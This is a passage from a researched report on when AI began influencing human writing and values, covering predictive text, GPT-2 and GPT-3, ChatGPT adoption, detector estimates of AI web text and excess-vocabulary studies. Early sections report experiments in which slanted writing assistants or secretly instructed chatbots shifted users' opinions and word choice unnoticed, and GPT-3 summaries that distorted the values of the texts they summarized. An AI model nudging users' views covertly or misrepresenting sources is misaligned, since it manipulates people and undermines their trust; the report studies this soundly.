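Few people noticed the slant. Even among participants who probably disagreed with their assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, and only about 20% thought the assistant had affected their argument.

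Jakesch and colleagues could not establish why opinions shifted. If the assistant had gradually persuaded people with new arguments, its effect should have grown from one sentence to the next, but it was present from the first sentence. People without a firm view may instead work out what they think from what they have just written. The experiment covered one topic in one sitting, and the researchers expected the change to be temporary.

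A later experiment produced a similar result with other topics, including the death penalty. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports that people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who wrote alone, even if they accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the suggestions may therefore be enough to shift people's views, so counting accepted words could understate predictive text's influence.

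Showing people an AI assistant's values may make them use it less. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) had 149 people in India and the United States write short texts with suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some of them first saw charts of the AI's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey. On average, the AI's share of the text was about 20% lower in the groups that saw such charts. The only statistically clear drop was among people who saw the AI's answers before answering any values questions themselves. The AI supplied 24% of their text, compared with 36% for people who saw no chart.

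Most of the suggestions were unrelated to the values in the charts, so the reminder that an AI can have values may have mattered more than the details. The AI supplied 44% of the Indian participants' text, compared with 18% of the Americans'. If reliance on predictive text differed this much between countries in earlier years, its influence probably began at different times too.

### From the experiments back to 2018

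The assistant that changed opinions in 2023 was very different from the one that Gmail users had in 2018 and 2019.

| | Smart Compose | The assistant in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of suggestions | Usually a few words, at most a sentence | Two sentences or more |
| When they appeared | When the score passed a threshold | Whenever the writer paused for three-quarters of a second |
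| Point of view | None chosen, though it could copy biases in people's emails | Set to argue one side |
| Typical content | "Look forward to seeing you" | Arguments for or against social media |
| Size of the model | 78 to 507 million adjustable numbers in the versions tested | 175 billion |

Google used a small model partly because suggestions had to appear within 60 milliseconds in nine cases out of ten.

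Most of these differences would make Smart Compose less persuasive. Baumler and Daumé cite work by Dhillon and colleagues in which paragraph-length suggestions influenced users' opinions more than shorter ones did. A suggestion of a few polite words also contains no argument for the writer to adopt. The experiments therefore show how predictive text can change opinions, but they don't measure how much it did so before 2020.

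Baumler and Daumé cite a survey in which 44% of Americans said they used predictive text at least somewhat often, though the share was probably lower in 2018. By a rough calculation, predictive text would have had to move these users' opinions by an average of about 2.3 percentage points to move national opinion by one point. That is nearly a quarter of the 10-point difference that Jakesch and colleagues found with an assistant designed to argue for one side.

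Ordinary predictive text could have shifted people's views on an issue only if its suggestions consistently favored one side. Its best-documented bias is towards cheerful and agreeable wording, which is not a position on immigration or marriage. However, people used these systems every day for years, while participants in the experiments used an assistant once. A small effect could build up with repetition or fade between uses.

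### The case for 2018

One argument for a 2018 cutoff is caution, because if a later archive turned out to contain too much text suggested by software, nobody could filter it out. Gmail had well over a billion users, and many would not have noticed or remembered which phrases came from the software. Researchers can find and remove many machine translations, but an accepted suggestion looks like something the writer might have typed anyway.

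A suggestion does not alter the written record if the writer would have typed the same words anyway. By Chen and colleagues' figures, this was true of about two-thirds of Smart Compose's suggestions. Most of the rest would have changed a routine phrase in a private email, which would never enter a public archive and reveals little about the sender's values. The number of people with access to the feature is therefore a poor measure of its influence.

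Predictive text is a bigger problem for research on vocabulary. If phone keyboards removed one in six unexpected words, as in the caption experiment, an archive of posts typed on phones would make the language look more uniform than it was. A cutoff at 2018 would not solve this, because phone keyboards suggested words before Smart Compose did. An archivist who wanted only unassisted wording would need an earlier date, or a way to separate posts typed on phones from those typed on computers.

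A strict archive of unassisted writing would therefore have to end before 2018, although the best estimate of when predictive text began to change opinions is later. Predictive text alone is a weak reason to exclude surveys from 2018 or 2019 from a record of values, because the error it introduced was probably well below one percentage point on most public questions. No experiment has measured that error directly.

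## GPT-3 as the starting point, 2020

Unlike Smart Compose, which could finish a sentence, GPT-3 could write a whole article from a headline. OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, described the model in a paper in May 2020. Marcus and Davis noted in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) that by August hundreds of media outlets had written about it. The case for a cutoff in mid-2020 is that people could now publish machine-written arguments in bulk without readers noticing, so an archivist could no longer assume that a fluent opinion piece had a human author.

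### Whether readers could tell

OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes a test in which about 80 Americans read news articles of around 500 words and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. Their accuracy was about 88% for a deliberately weak model but only 52% for GPT-3, and guessing would have given 50%. The article that fooled the most people, which reported that the United Methodist Church was splitting over gay marriage, was judged correctly only 12% of the time.

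GPT-3 was well suited to news reports of this length. In longer passages it sometimes repeated itself, contradicted itself or lost coherence. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research, reports that people are better at spotting machine text when they have more of it to read. They do poorly at finding the point where a model takes over from a human writer partway through a passage. Even with a model about the size of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, graduate students in AI found that point only 23% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. These tests did not measure whether machine text persuaded readers.

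### From GPT-2 to general access

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only the smallest version, partly because it worried that people would use the model for disinformation. Larger versions followed in May and August. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates the full model's release to 5 November. In a Cornell experiment that OpenAI cited, 72% of one group found articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for articles from the New York Times. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, so the result overstates what the model could do unaided.

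In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Max Weiss, then a medical student at Harvard, describes using a program in 2019 to submit 1,001 machine-written comments to a US government consultation on a proposed change to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Weiss stopped the program when its comments made up more than half of the total, and then withdrew them. According to the technology site Input, the program used GPT-2.

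People could already use machines to write arguments in bulk months before GPT-3. Anyone could download GPT-2 and run it privately, whereas OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and controlled who used it. From 11 June 2020, OpenAI offered access to selected customers, reviewed each application before it went live, and banned spam and astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigns). It licensed the model to Microsoft that September. OpenAI did not drop the waiting list for developers in supported countries until 18 November 2021, and its rules still prohibited content meant to influence politics.

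If the cutoff marks when AI could first produce arguments in bulk, November 2019, when OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, is a better choice than mid-2020. The case for GPT-3 has to rest on how much better it wrote than GPT-2.

### 4.5 billion words a day

In *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), OpenAI reported that more than 300 applications were using the model, which generated an average of 4.5 billion words a day. Most of those words probably never became public text. Users throw drafts away, and OpenAI's examples include software that summarized customer feedback for companies, searched news archives and produced dialogue for a virtual-reality character.

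The share of public text that GPT-3 wrote would be

s = pG / (H + pG)

where G is 4.5 billion words a day, p is the proportion of them that customers published, and H is the number of words a day that people wrote and published themselves. OpenAI did not report p, and H depends on what counts as public. The table below uses invented values for both. It also assumes that all of GPT-3's output was in English, that H covers only English text, and that no other model contributed anything.

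| Proportion of GPT-3's words published | GPT-3's share if people publish 10 billion words a day | GPT-3's share if people publish 50 billion words a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 31% | 8.3% |

In the earlier example of an archive used to measure support for a policy, machine posts had to reach 5% of the total to move the estimate by one percentage point. If people published 10 billion words a day, or 50 words each from 200 million people, customers would have had to publish about 12% of GPT-3's words to reach that share. If people published 50 billion, customers would have had to publish about 58%.

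For *Machine-Made Media*, Hanley and Durumeric (2023) collected English-language articles from 3,074 news websites, which published about 39,000 a day in January 2022. If the articles averaged 500 words, the sites published about 20 million words a day, less than 0.5% of GPT-3's daily output in 2021. Their detector flagged only about 1% of the articles as machine-written, so nearly all of GPT-3's words must have gone elsewhere.

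### Machine-written text before ChatGPT

Even that 1% may be mostly mistakes. The detector, trained on the output of 19 text generators, flagged 1.07% of the articles from January 2022, but in tests it also wrongly flagged between 0.7% and 1% of human-written articles. If it caught 97% of machine-written articles, as it did in the main tests, the true share was about 0.4% at the lower error rate and about 0.07% at the higher one. The share could be larger if much of the text was reworked human writing, because the detector caught only 64% of human-written articles that ChatGPT had rewritten.

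The higher error rate comes from a collection of articles published in 2015, which Hanley and Durumeric treated as entirely human-written. Some of those articles might have been automated, like the Associated Press earnings reports that Pant describes. By 2019, Bloomberg was using a program called Cyborg for nearly a third of its articles, and other news outlets had automated reports on minor-league baseball and earthquakes.

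Programs of this kind mostly insert new figures into prepared sentences instead of learning from data, so they would not count as AI under the rule adopted earlier. The flagged articles on mainstream sites were most often about business. One, from Reuters, reported the day's movements in share indexes. Such a report seems unlikely to change a reader's values, and a 2020 cutoff would leave years of similar reports in the archive anyway.

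Simple software had also been producing political argument. Weiss notes that more than 21 million of the 22 million public comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality showed signs of search-and-replace, which swaps words in a standard text. Analysts could recognize those comments by their shared pattern. Text written by language models lacks this pattern, so later campaigns would be harder to find.

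In an early GPT-3 hoax in the summer of 2020, Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, used the model to write a self-help blog under a pseudonym. TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) reports that the first post, which advised unproductive people to stop overthinking, reached the top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The blog had 26,000 views in a week but only 60 new subscribers. Porr wrote each headline and introduction and chose the best of several outputs, so a person still decided what readers saw.

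Marketing probably accounted for more text than hoaxes did. By 2022, companies such as AI Writer were selling machine-written articles, and Hanley and Durumeric used some of these articles to test their detector. But they searched only sites that earlier lists had labelled as news, and skipped anything shorter than about 140 words. Their low figure is therefore weak evidence about product pages, reviews, comments or new sites set up to attract advertising.

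### What GPT-3 did to other people's values

GPT-3 could also distort opinions that people had already expressed. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) report tests they ran in 2021, before OpenAI opened the model to the public. They asked GPT-3 to summarize laws, speeches and philosophical works that expressed clear values, often values likely to clash with majority views in the United States.

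| Text | Summaries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law | 6 | 4 kept the law's values, 1 reversed them |
| Simone de Beauvoir on men's fantasies of domination | 9 | 6 altered her values |
| Angela Merkel's 2015 speech on refugees | 20 | 10 altered her values |
| French government statement on secularism | 12 | 1 kept its values |
| UN convention on women's rights | 8 | 7 kept its values |

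The Australian law makes gun ownership a privilege that depends on public safety. One GPT-3 summary of it included a warning that the government would end up confiscating all firearms and a call for Australians to have their representatives vote against the bill. De Beauvoir's criticism of men became a claim that women are attracted to dangerous men, and Merkel's appeal on behalf of refugees became a call to limit immigration. Johnson and colleagues trace the changes to GPT-3's training data, which was 93% English and drew heavily on American sources.

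That explanation is plausible, but the tests don't rule out a simpler one. Early GPT-3 was poor at following instructions and often continued a text in a likely way instead. One of the two prompts was "TL;DR", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read". On a forum, it may introduce a commenter's opinion as easily as a neutral summary. The scoring also required judgement. One of the UN summaries included the claim that abortion is a human right. The passage contains no such claim, but Johnson and colleagues appear to have counted the summary as faithful.

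Johnson and colleagues show that GPT-3 could distort the values in a text when summarizing it, but they did not test whether the summaries changed readers' values. They picked difficult texts, ran each one a few times, and describe their examples as illustrative rather than statistically representative. The effect on the public would depend on how many people read such summaries and how far a distorted one moved them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of adults read one summary each, that half of the summaries were distorted in the same direction, and that each distorted summary moved support for a policy among its readers by 5 points. National opinion would then shift by 0.025 points.

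The co-writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues is better evidence that GPT-3 could change minds. Their one-sided assistant shifted its users' opinions by 10 points. But even with an effect that large, a tenth of all adults would have had to use assistants with the same slant to move national opinion by one point. Nothing in OpenAI's figures for 2021 suggests use on that scale.

### The cost of giving up 2020 to 2022

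A cutoff in June 2020 would exclude nearly 30 months of records from before ChatGPT. During that time people argued about lockdowns, vaccines, policing, a disputed American election and the invasion of Ukraine. Much of what they wrote was about how to weigh freedom against safety, or what they owed to strangers. Better evidence on those questions would be hard to find, and no later archive could replace it.

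At their January 2022 rate, the 3,074 news sites alone would have published about 36 million articles over the period. If between 0.07% and 0.4% of those were machine-written, the keeper would throw out between 260 and 1,400 human-written articles to remove each machine-written one, and many of the articles removed would be market reports. Leaving the machine-written articles in would do little harm. Even if support for some policy were 20 points higher in the machine-written 0.4% than in the rest, the archive's overall figure would be wrong by only 0.08 points.

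This precaution is not worthwhile for newspapers, and even less so for surveys, because machine-written articles can affect survey answers only through the people who read them. It makes more sense for anonymous comments, reviews and marketing pages. Weiss outnumbered the public in a consultation with only a thousand comments, and there is no good estimate of how much machine-written text reached such places before 2022. A keeper worried about these sources should stop in November 2019, when GPT-2 became available to anyone, rather than wait for GPT-3.

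The keeper could also store the later material separately, with its dates, so that researchers can check whether including it changes an answer. If the answer stays the same, the choice between 2019 and 2022 matters less for that question. A change would not prove contamination, because the pandemic also affected what people thought and wrote about.

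## ChatGPT as the starting point, November 2022

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let anyone who signed up ask a language model questions in ordinary words for free. GPT-3 had reached most people only through other companies' products, if at all. The launch is the usual choice for the start of AI influence, partly because the date is public, the product spread quickly, and many researchers already divide their data at that point. Their measurements show a clear break in written English, though it came a few months after the launch.

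### From launch to 1.2 billion weekly users

Most of the figures below come from a Korean news report, *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026). The January 2023 figure comes from *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). The latest comes from IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), which reports an interview with OpenAI's head of consumer products. The last column divides weekly users by a world population of 8 billion.

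| Date | Users | Share of the world's people |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2022 | 1 million sign-ups | |
| By late January 2023 | Over 100 million in total | |
| By November 2023 | 100 million a week | 1.3% |
| August 2024 | 200 million a week | 2.5% |
| October 2025 | 800 million a week | 10% |
| February 2026 | 900 million a week | 11% |
| July 2026 | 1 billion a week | 13% |
| November 2026 | 1.2 billion a week | 15% |

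The January 2023 total includes people who tried ChatGPT once and left, so the number of weekly users took much longer to reach 100 million.

If mass exposure means that a tenth of the world's people use a system every week, ChatGPT reached it in about October 2025, almost three years after its launch. With a threshold of 1%, the date falls in 2023. These figures leave out users of other chatbots and people who never open ChatGPT but read text it generated in a colleague's email or on a web page.

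### How much of the web contains AI text

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimated the share of web pages with text that a language model had written or edited. They used 71 scans of the public web from January 2019 to August 2026, made by Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes its scans openly. From each scan they drew about 20,000 websites, chosen to include both heavily linked and obscure ones, and picked pages at random from each site. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of text, which left 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 websites.

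Open Pangram, which was trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing, then classified all the pages. Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, classified only the pages with some English.

Both programs make many mistakes. In one standard test, Open Pangram caught about 72% of fully AI-written English texts but only 36% of AI texts in other languages. It also flagged 4.5% of the English pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of the bilingual ones, though people presumably wrote nearly all of these pages. The raw share of flagged pages is therefore a poor estimate of the share with AI text.

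The correction is easiest to see with a single detector. Let θ be the true share of AI pages, a the share of AI pages that the detector catches, and b the share of human pages that it flags by mistake. The share of all pages that it flags is

f = aθ + b(1 − θ),

which gives

θ = (f − b) / (a − b).

If a detector catches 70% of AI pages, wrongly flags 5% of human ones, and flags 20% of a crawl, the true AI share is (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or about 23%. Visokay and colleagues combined two detectors in a larger statistical model, with separate error rates for different languages and kinds of page. They also weighted the results to match the mix of pages in each crawl.

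By their estimate, 23.6% of pages contained AI text in August 2026. The share had grown by an average of 0.2 percentage points a year from January 2019 to February 2023, by 4.6 points a year from then until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Working back from the final figure gives about 1.9% in February 2023 and 10.9% in January 2025. Straight lines between these points, and between the equivalent points for each language group, give rough dates for three thresholds:

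| Share of pages with AI text | All pages | English only | No English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | October 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
| 10% | November 2024 | March 2024 | February 2025 |
| 20% | March 2026 | June 2025 | Not by August 2026 |

The earliest dates are probably a few months too early. Sites ending in .com had more AI text than any other type, but they had reached only 7.0% by February or March 2024. The straight line puts the whole web at nearly that level by then, though its true share must have been lower. The whole web therefore probably passed 5% around the start of 2024.

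These shares cover everything online at the time, including years-old pages. Newly published pages contain more AI text. Visokay and colleagues cite work by Dolezal and colleagues that found AI text in about 35% of newly archived English pages by mid-2025. The straight line gives about 20% for all English pages at that time. An archivist who sorts pages by publication date would therefore find that AI text passed each threshold earlier than the table suggests.

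Other estimates are lower. Pew Research Center used a detector that flagged 10% of English pages in 2026, and did not correct for the detector's errors. With a similar way of counting pages, Visokay and colleagues' detector would still have flagged roughly 13% to 19%, so the difference in counting explains only part of the gap.

The growth was also uneven. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages from the least linked sites and 11.6% of pages from the most linked ones. The share was 29.5% on .com sites but about 6% on American government and university sites. Nearly four-fifths of the growth since 2021 came from the two least linked groups of sites, which include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. Such pages matter for studying vocabulary or training a model, but few people would consult them to learn what the public thinks is right and wrong.

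The crawls miss most social media, where people do argue about values. The 5% threshold from the earlier example, in which an archive was used to measure support for a policy, also doesn't apply directly here, because that example assumed that machine posts expressed different opinions from human ones. Here the AI share includes pages that a person wrote and a model only polished, and many of those presumably still express the author's own opinions.

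### Were the earlier pages really clean?

Visokay and colleagues found very little AI text before 2022 partly because they assumed there was very little. They treated the 30 crawls from January 2019 to December 2021 as a control period, assuming that almost every page flagged in them was a detector's mistake. They used those flags to set the false-positive rate, b in the formula. If a detector flagged 5% of pages in 2020, this method would attribute nearly all of those flags to error, whatever the pages contained. The study therefore can't independently prove that the web had very little AI text before 2022.

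The estimates for those years depend heavily on the assumption. The model began with an expectation of about 1% AI text for a typical kind of page in the first crawl. Working back from the reported growth gives about 1.1% for the whole web in January 2019, before OpenAI had announced GPT-2. Most of that 1.1% probably comes from the starting assumption and leftover detector error. The 2019 estimate for one group of sites was as high as 4.9%, so a finding of 5% for a particular part of the web is not strong evidence that it contained AI text.

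The assumption distorts the estimated growth much less. In the example with one detector, if 2% of the control pages were really AI text, the true false-positive rate would be about 3.7% instead of 5%, and the estimate for the later crawl would rise from 23.1% to 24.6%. Both periods would contain more AI text than the study had found, but the increase between them would only change from 23.1 to 22.6 percentage points.

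Visokay and colleagues also checked a random sample of 20,100 control pages with Pangram 4, a stronger commercial detector. It flagged only two, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. This is good evidence that the early pages contained little text of the kind that recent models produce. It is weaker evidence about older models, because the detectors were tested mostly on texts from models of 2023 or later. The two Pangram detectors also come from the same company and tend to miss the same texts.

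Even a perfect result would not have ruled out machine translation, because these detectors were not built to find it. More than a third of the Yiddish web pages described earlier, which date from before ChatGPT, appeared to be translations by software.

If a detector flags more pages each year after 2021, AI text may be spreading or the detector may be getting worse at recognizing human writing. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the detector's error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed the same. When they let the false-positive rate drift freely in a pilot on part of the data, the estimated share of AI text at the end of the series fell to between 9% and 22%. They rejected this version because it could attribute almost any rise to detector error, though it fitted the pilot data about as well. The other versions that kept the single change and let the share of AI text vary over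 time all gave between 22.3% and 24.2%. Because they all assume a single change in error rates, their agreement doesn't test that assumption.

### Counting words in scientific papers

Word counts can show a change without a detector. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea of excess deaths, the deaths in an epidemic beyond the number expected from earlier years. They examined 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they extended a straight line through the shares of abstracts containing it in 2021 and 2022 to predict its 2024 share, then compared the prediction with the actual share.

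"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. A common word can increase by a much smaller ratio and still be a better measure of how many abstracts changed. The share containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that language models had worked on at least 5.2% of abstracts. To catch more of them, Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts with at least one word from a list. A list of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%, and a separate list of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4%. Their final estimate for 2024 was at least 13.5%. The true share could be higher because some model-edited abstracts would contain none of the listed words.

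For comparison, the same calculation with four words for Covid and its virus gave 6.9% in 2021, at the peak of pandemic research. The new words of the pandemic years were nearly all about the disease, while those of 2024 were nearly all stylistic.

Kobak and colleagues also ran the calculation for every year from 2013, which partly makes up for the circularity in the web study. Because they searched the whole vocabulary, they could have found a sudden change of style in any of those years, even one caused by a model that overused different words. They found none before 2023, so language models probably did not rewrite a large share of abstracts in 2020 or 2021. The check covers only biomedical abstracts, though, and could have missed a few hundred AI-written ones a year.

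Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, applied an improved version to the full text of 1.2 million biomedical papers. A model can't add a word to the count of a paper that would have contained it anyway. The extra papers must therefore come from those that would have lacked it. If o is the share of papers that contain the word and e is the expected share, then the share with AI help is at least

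(o − e) / (1 − e).

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. Dividing the 17-point gap by the 67% of abstracts expected not to contain the word gives a lower limit of 25% for the share edited by a model. With a well-chosen list of words, almost every abstract that a model has edited contains at least one of them, so the lower limit is close to the true share. In simulations, the result was always within two percentage points of the true share.

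| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

A paper counts towards the 89% if a model helped with any part of it, even if it only tidied one paragraph. Among passages of equal length from December 2025, 68% of those from discussion sections showed signs of AI help, compared with 32% of those from methods sections. Scientists use discussion sections to interpret their results and argue for their importance, so a model has more opportunity to influence opinions there, though word counts can't show whether it did.

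The expected frequencies also become less reliable with time, since those for December 2025 depend on a trend that ended three years earlier. Some scientists may have started to write "crucial" more often because they read it everywhere, while others avoid such words so they don't appear to have used a chatbot. Holzwarth and colleagues think both effects are small compared with direct editing, and surveys of scientists' self-reported AI use broadly support this view. The raw increases are also very large. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that "underscore" appeared in about 3% of biomedical papers in 2022 and nearly 30% in 2025.

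In this series the rise begins in early 2023. Scientific papers can take months to appear, so student essays may give a better idea of how soon people began to use ChatGPT for writing. Leppänen, Aunimo and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers*, studied 56,878 essays from a free online course on the ethics of AI at the University of Helsinki. Average length jumped around March 2023, about four months after the launch. Before ChatGPT the essays averaged about 150 words and punctuation marks, and from December 2023 onwards they averaged 230. "Delve" became ten times as common. Students on an AI course may well have started using ChatGPT sooner than most people, so most people probably took longer than four months.

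### Different dates for different sites and languages

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned ChatGPT's answers on 5 December 2022, five days after the launch. Its moderators said the answers read well but were often wrong, and arrived faster than volunteers could check them. Many other sites in its network, Stack Exchange, which covers subjects from parenting to role-playing games, announced similar rules.

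Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, counted 56 marker words in 3.8 million answers on 170 Stack Exchange sites. From the second quarter of 2023, the words' frequency was about 14% above its earlier trend. To test whether ordinary drift could explain this, Liu made 1,000 lists of other words that had been equally common. The largest rise for any of these lists was about 7%.

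The increase varied widely between sites. Using data from before ChatGPT, Liu ranked the sites by how often people edited answers soon after posting them. Marker words rose about 29% more than comparable words on the least edited third of sites, but did not rise at all on the most edited third. People who carefully revise their own answers may have been less inclined to use a chatbot, or they may have used one and then removed the marker words. However, the pattern also appeared among answers that nobody had edited, so editing after posting can't be the whole explanation. Liu had no data on who used ChatGPT.

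The result also depends on the choice of words. On these sites "crucial" and "ensure" became more common, but "delve", the best-known marker, did not. An archivist who searched only for "delve" would have concluded that ChatGPT had no effect on the network.

Language makes a larger difference to the date. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Lee (2026) applied the excess-vocabulary method to 398,296 Korean abstracts published from 2018 to August 2026. Most of these articles also have an English abstract, so Lee could compare the two languages for the same authors and subjects. Marker words rose in the English abstracts in 2023 but did not begin to rise in the Korean ones until late 2024.

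The change in Korean was large once it came. A verb meaning "suggest" or "imply" appeared in 21.4% of abstracts in 2026, compared with an expected 5.3%, while a plainer verb meaning "look into" fell to a quarter of its expected frequency. Using many such words, Lee estimated that language models were used on at least 7.8% of Korean abstracts in 2024, 20.6% in 2025 and 33.0% in 2026. Part of this could come from changes in the journals' topics. Counting only the words that clearly concern style lowers the 2026 estimate to 14.7%.

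The most natural explanation is that Korean scholars first used chatbots for help with English, which many of them find harder to write, and only later for Korean. But finding no marker words in 2023 doesn't prove that models wrote no Korean that year. Early models may have written Korean in a style that these words don't identify, and Lee found that the marker words changed from one generation of models to the next.

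Even within English-language biomedicine, signs of AI use differ widely between countries. Holzwarth and colleagues found them in 85% of 2025 papers from South Korea, but 28% of those from the United Kingdom. Native English speakers may use chatbots less, or may be better at noticing and deleting phrases that chatbots often use.

### From writing to speech

A marker word in a scientific paper may have come from a model without the author ever thinking of it. Yakura and colleagues therefore looked for ChatGPT's vocabulary in unscripted podcast conversations, where people have to produce the words themselves. They trained a program to recognize unscripted talk from features such as hesitations and self-corrections, and kept 824,634 English-language episodes published between 2017 and April 2026, containing about 737,000 hours of conversation.

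The study used a synthetic control to estimate how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. It took words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses, and weighted them so that their combined popularity matched that of "delve" as closely as possible before the launch. Their combined popularity after the launch, with the same weights, is the estimate for "delve" without ChatGPT. The estimate would be wrong if ChatGPT had also changed how often people use the comparison words, but a large error seems unlikely because ChatGPT overuses them so little.

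Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's launch, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than the synthetic control predicted, with a margin of error from 22% to 63%. The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts and only 9% in a sample covering all subjects. There was a slight fall in sports podcasts.

The increase peaked around the middle of 2024, and by early 2026 "delve" was 15% below its predicted level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the sample covering all subjects. By then the word had become a well-known sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Speakers may have started to avoid it. Other words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed above their predicted levels.

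Yakura and colleagues then checked whether use of these words had already been rising. They took the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most and repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened in each of 28 earlier months. The 18 months following each of these dates ended before the real launch. On average, the words showed no increase. An increase appeared only when the period studied extended past November 2022. This is a stronger test than the control period in the web study because it could have revealed an earlier change.

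They also ran an experiment with 496 people to find out whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change someone's vocabulary. Each person played a picture-guessing game with an AI partner that had secret instructions to prefer certain words, such as "mug" over "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud without the AI. They used the AI's preferred word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the AI's choice of words.

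People pick up words from human partners in much the same way and to a similar degree. The experiment suggests that a chatbot counts as a conversation partner in this respect. The experiment ended minutes after the game, so it can't show how long the new habit lasts. Participants could also switch easily between "mug" and "cup" because they had no reason to prefer either word. Someone with firm views on abortion has reasons to prefer "unborn child" or "fetus" and might not switch so readily.

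The effect on speech was much smaller than the effect on writing. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many biomedical abstracts as expected in 2024, while "delve" peaked at roughly one and a half times its expected frequency in science podcasts. Most of the change in papers must therefore come from text that models wrote or edited, and much less from people who had adopted the words. Some of the change in podcasts may also come from model-written text, since a host can read out a question drafted by ChatGPT during an otherwise spontaneous conversation.

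### What changed in November 2022

The launch of ChatGPT is a good cutoff for archives of written English. Several independent kinds of evidence place the break within about six months after it. Stopping earlier in 2022 would gain little. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, on which ChatGPT was based, came into use at the start of that year, but calculating from the figures in Visokay et al. gives about 1.9% of web pages with AI text in both December 2021 and February 2023. For Korean abstracts, the same cutoff may be almost two years earlier than necessary. An archivist who set a separate cutoff for each language could keep the later Korean abstracts, but early AI text in Korean may have gone undetected.

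Speech gives a less stable date. A researcher comparing podcasts from 2022 and early 2024 would have found that ChatGPT had made "delve" more popular, while one who waited until 2026 would have found the opposite. Both would have measured real effects of ChatGPT. People who avoid a word because chatbots use it are also speaking differently than they would have without AI, so this counts as influence under the formal definition too.

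None of these studies measured what people value. In Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals*, Yakura says that a shift in vocabulary "can, in turn, reshape thinking, culture, and public discourse". That is a reasonable hypothesis, but people can say "meticulous" more often without changing their minds about anything. A chatbot could also influence someone's views without affecting the words they use, so word counts can neither establish nor rule out an effect on values.

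The number of users limits how early ChatGPT could have had a large effect. If it had moved its weekly users' opinions by 10 percentage points in the same direction, as much as the one-sided assistant did in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, worldwide opinion would have shifted by only about 0.1 points in November 2023, and the shift would not have reached one point until October 2025. This estimate leaves out other chatbots and people influenced indirectly, but it also assumes a much stronger and more uniform push than ChatGPT probably gave. A single country where ChatGPT was more popular could have passed the threshold much sooner.

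## Checking the dates against surveys of values

Word counts show when chatbots changed how people write, but not whether they changed what anyone thinks is right. Surveys of values measure that directly, often using the same questions for decades. If AI had a large and sudden effect on values, the trend in people's answers should have changed soon after one of the candidate dates. Nobody appears to have shown such a change at any of those dates. But the surveys are infrequent and values change slowly, so researchers could easily have missed one.

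### When the surveys took place

The World Values Survey has asked people in more than 120 societies about religion, family, work, politics and morality since 1981. The US General Social Survey began in 1972 and the European Social Survey in 2002. The fieldwork dates in the table come from the World Values Survey's *WVS Wave 7 (2017-2022)*, the European Social Survey's *New Round 10 data release* and *Round 12 Survey Specification published*, and NORC, the research organization that runs the General Social Survey.

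| Survey | Fieldwork | Candidate dates during the fieldwork | Candidate dates after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, wave 5 | 2005–2009 | Google Translate (2006) | Facebook's learned feed (2011) and everything later |
| World Values Survey, wave 6 | 2010–2014 | Facebook's learned feed | Neural translation (2016), Smart Compose (2018), GPT-3 (2020), ChatGPT (2022) |
| World Values Survey, wave 7 | 2017 to mid-2023 | Smart Compose, GPT-3, ChatGPT | None |
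| World Values Survey, wave 8 | From January 2024 | None | None |
| European Social Survey, round 1 | 2002/03 | None | All of them |
| European Social Survey, round 10 | September 2020 to August 2022 | None | ChatGPT |
| European Social Survey, round 11 | 2023/24 | None | None |
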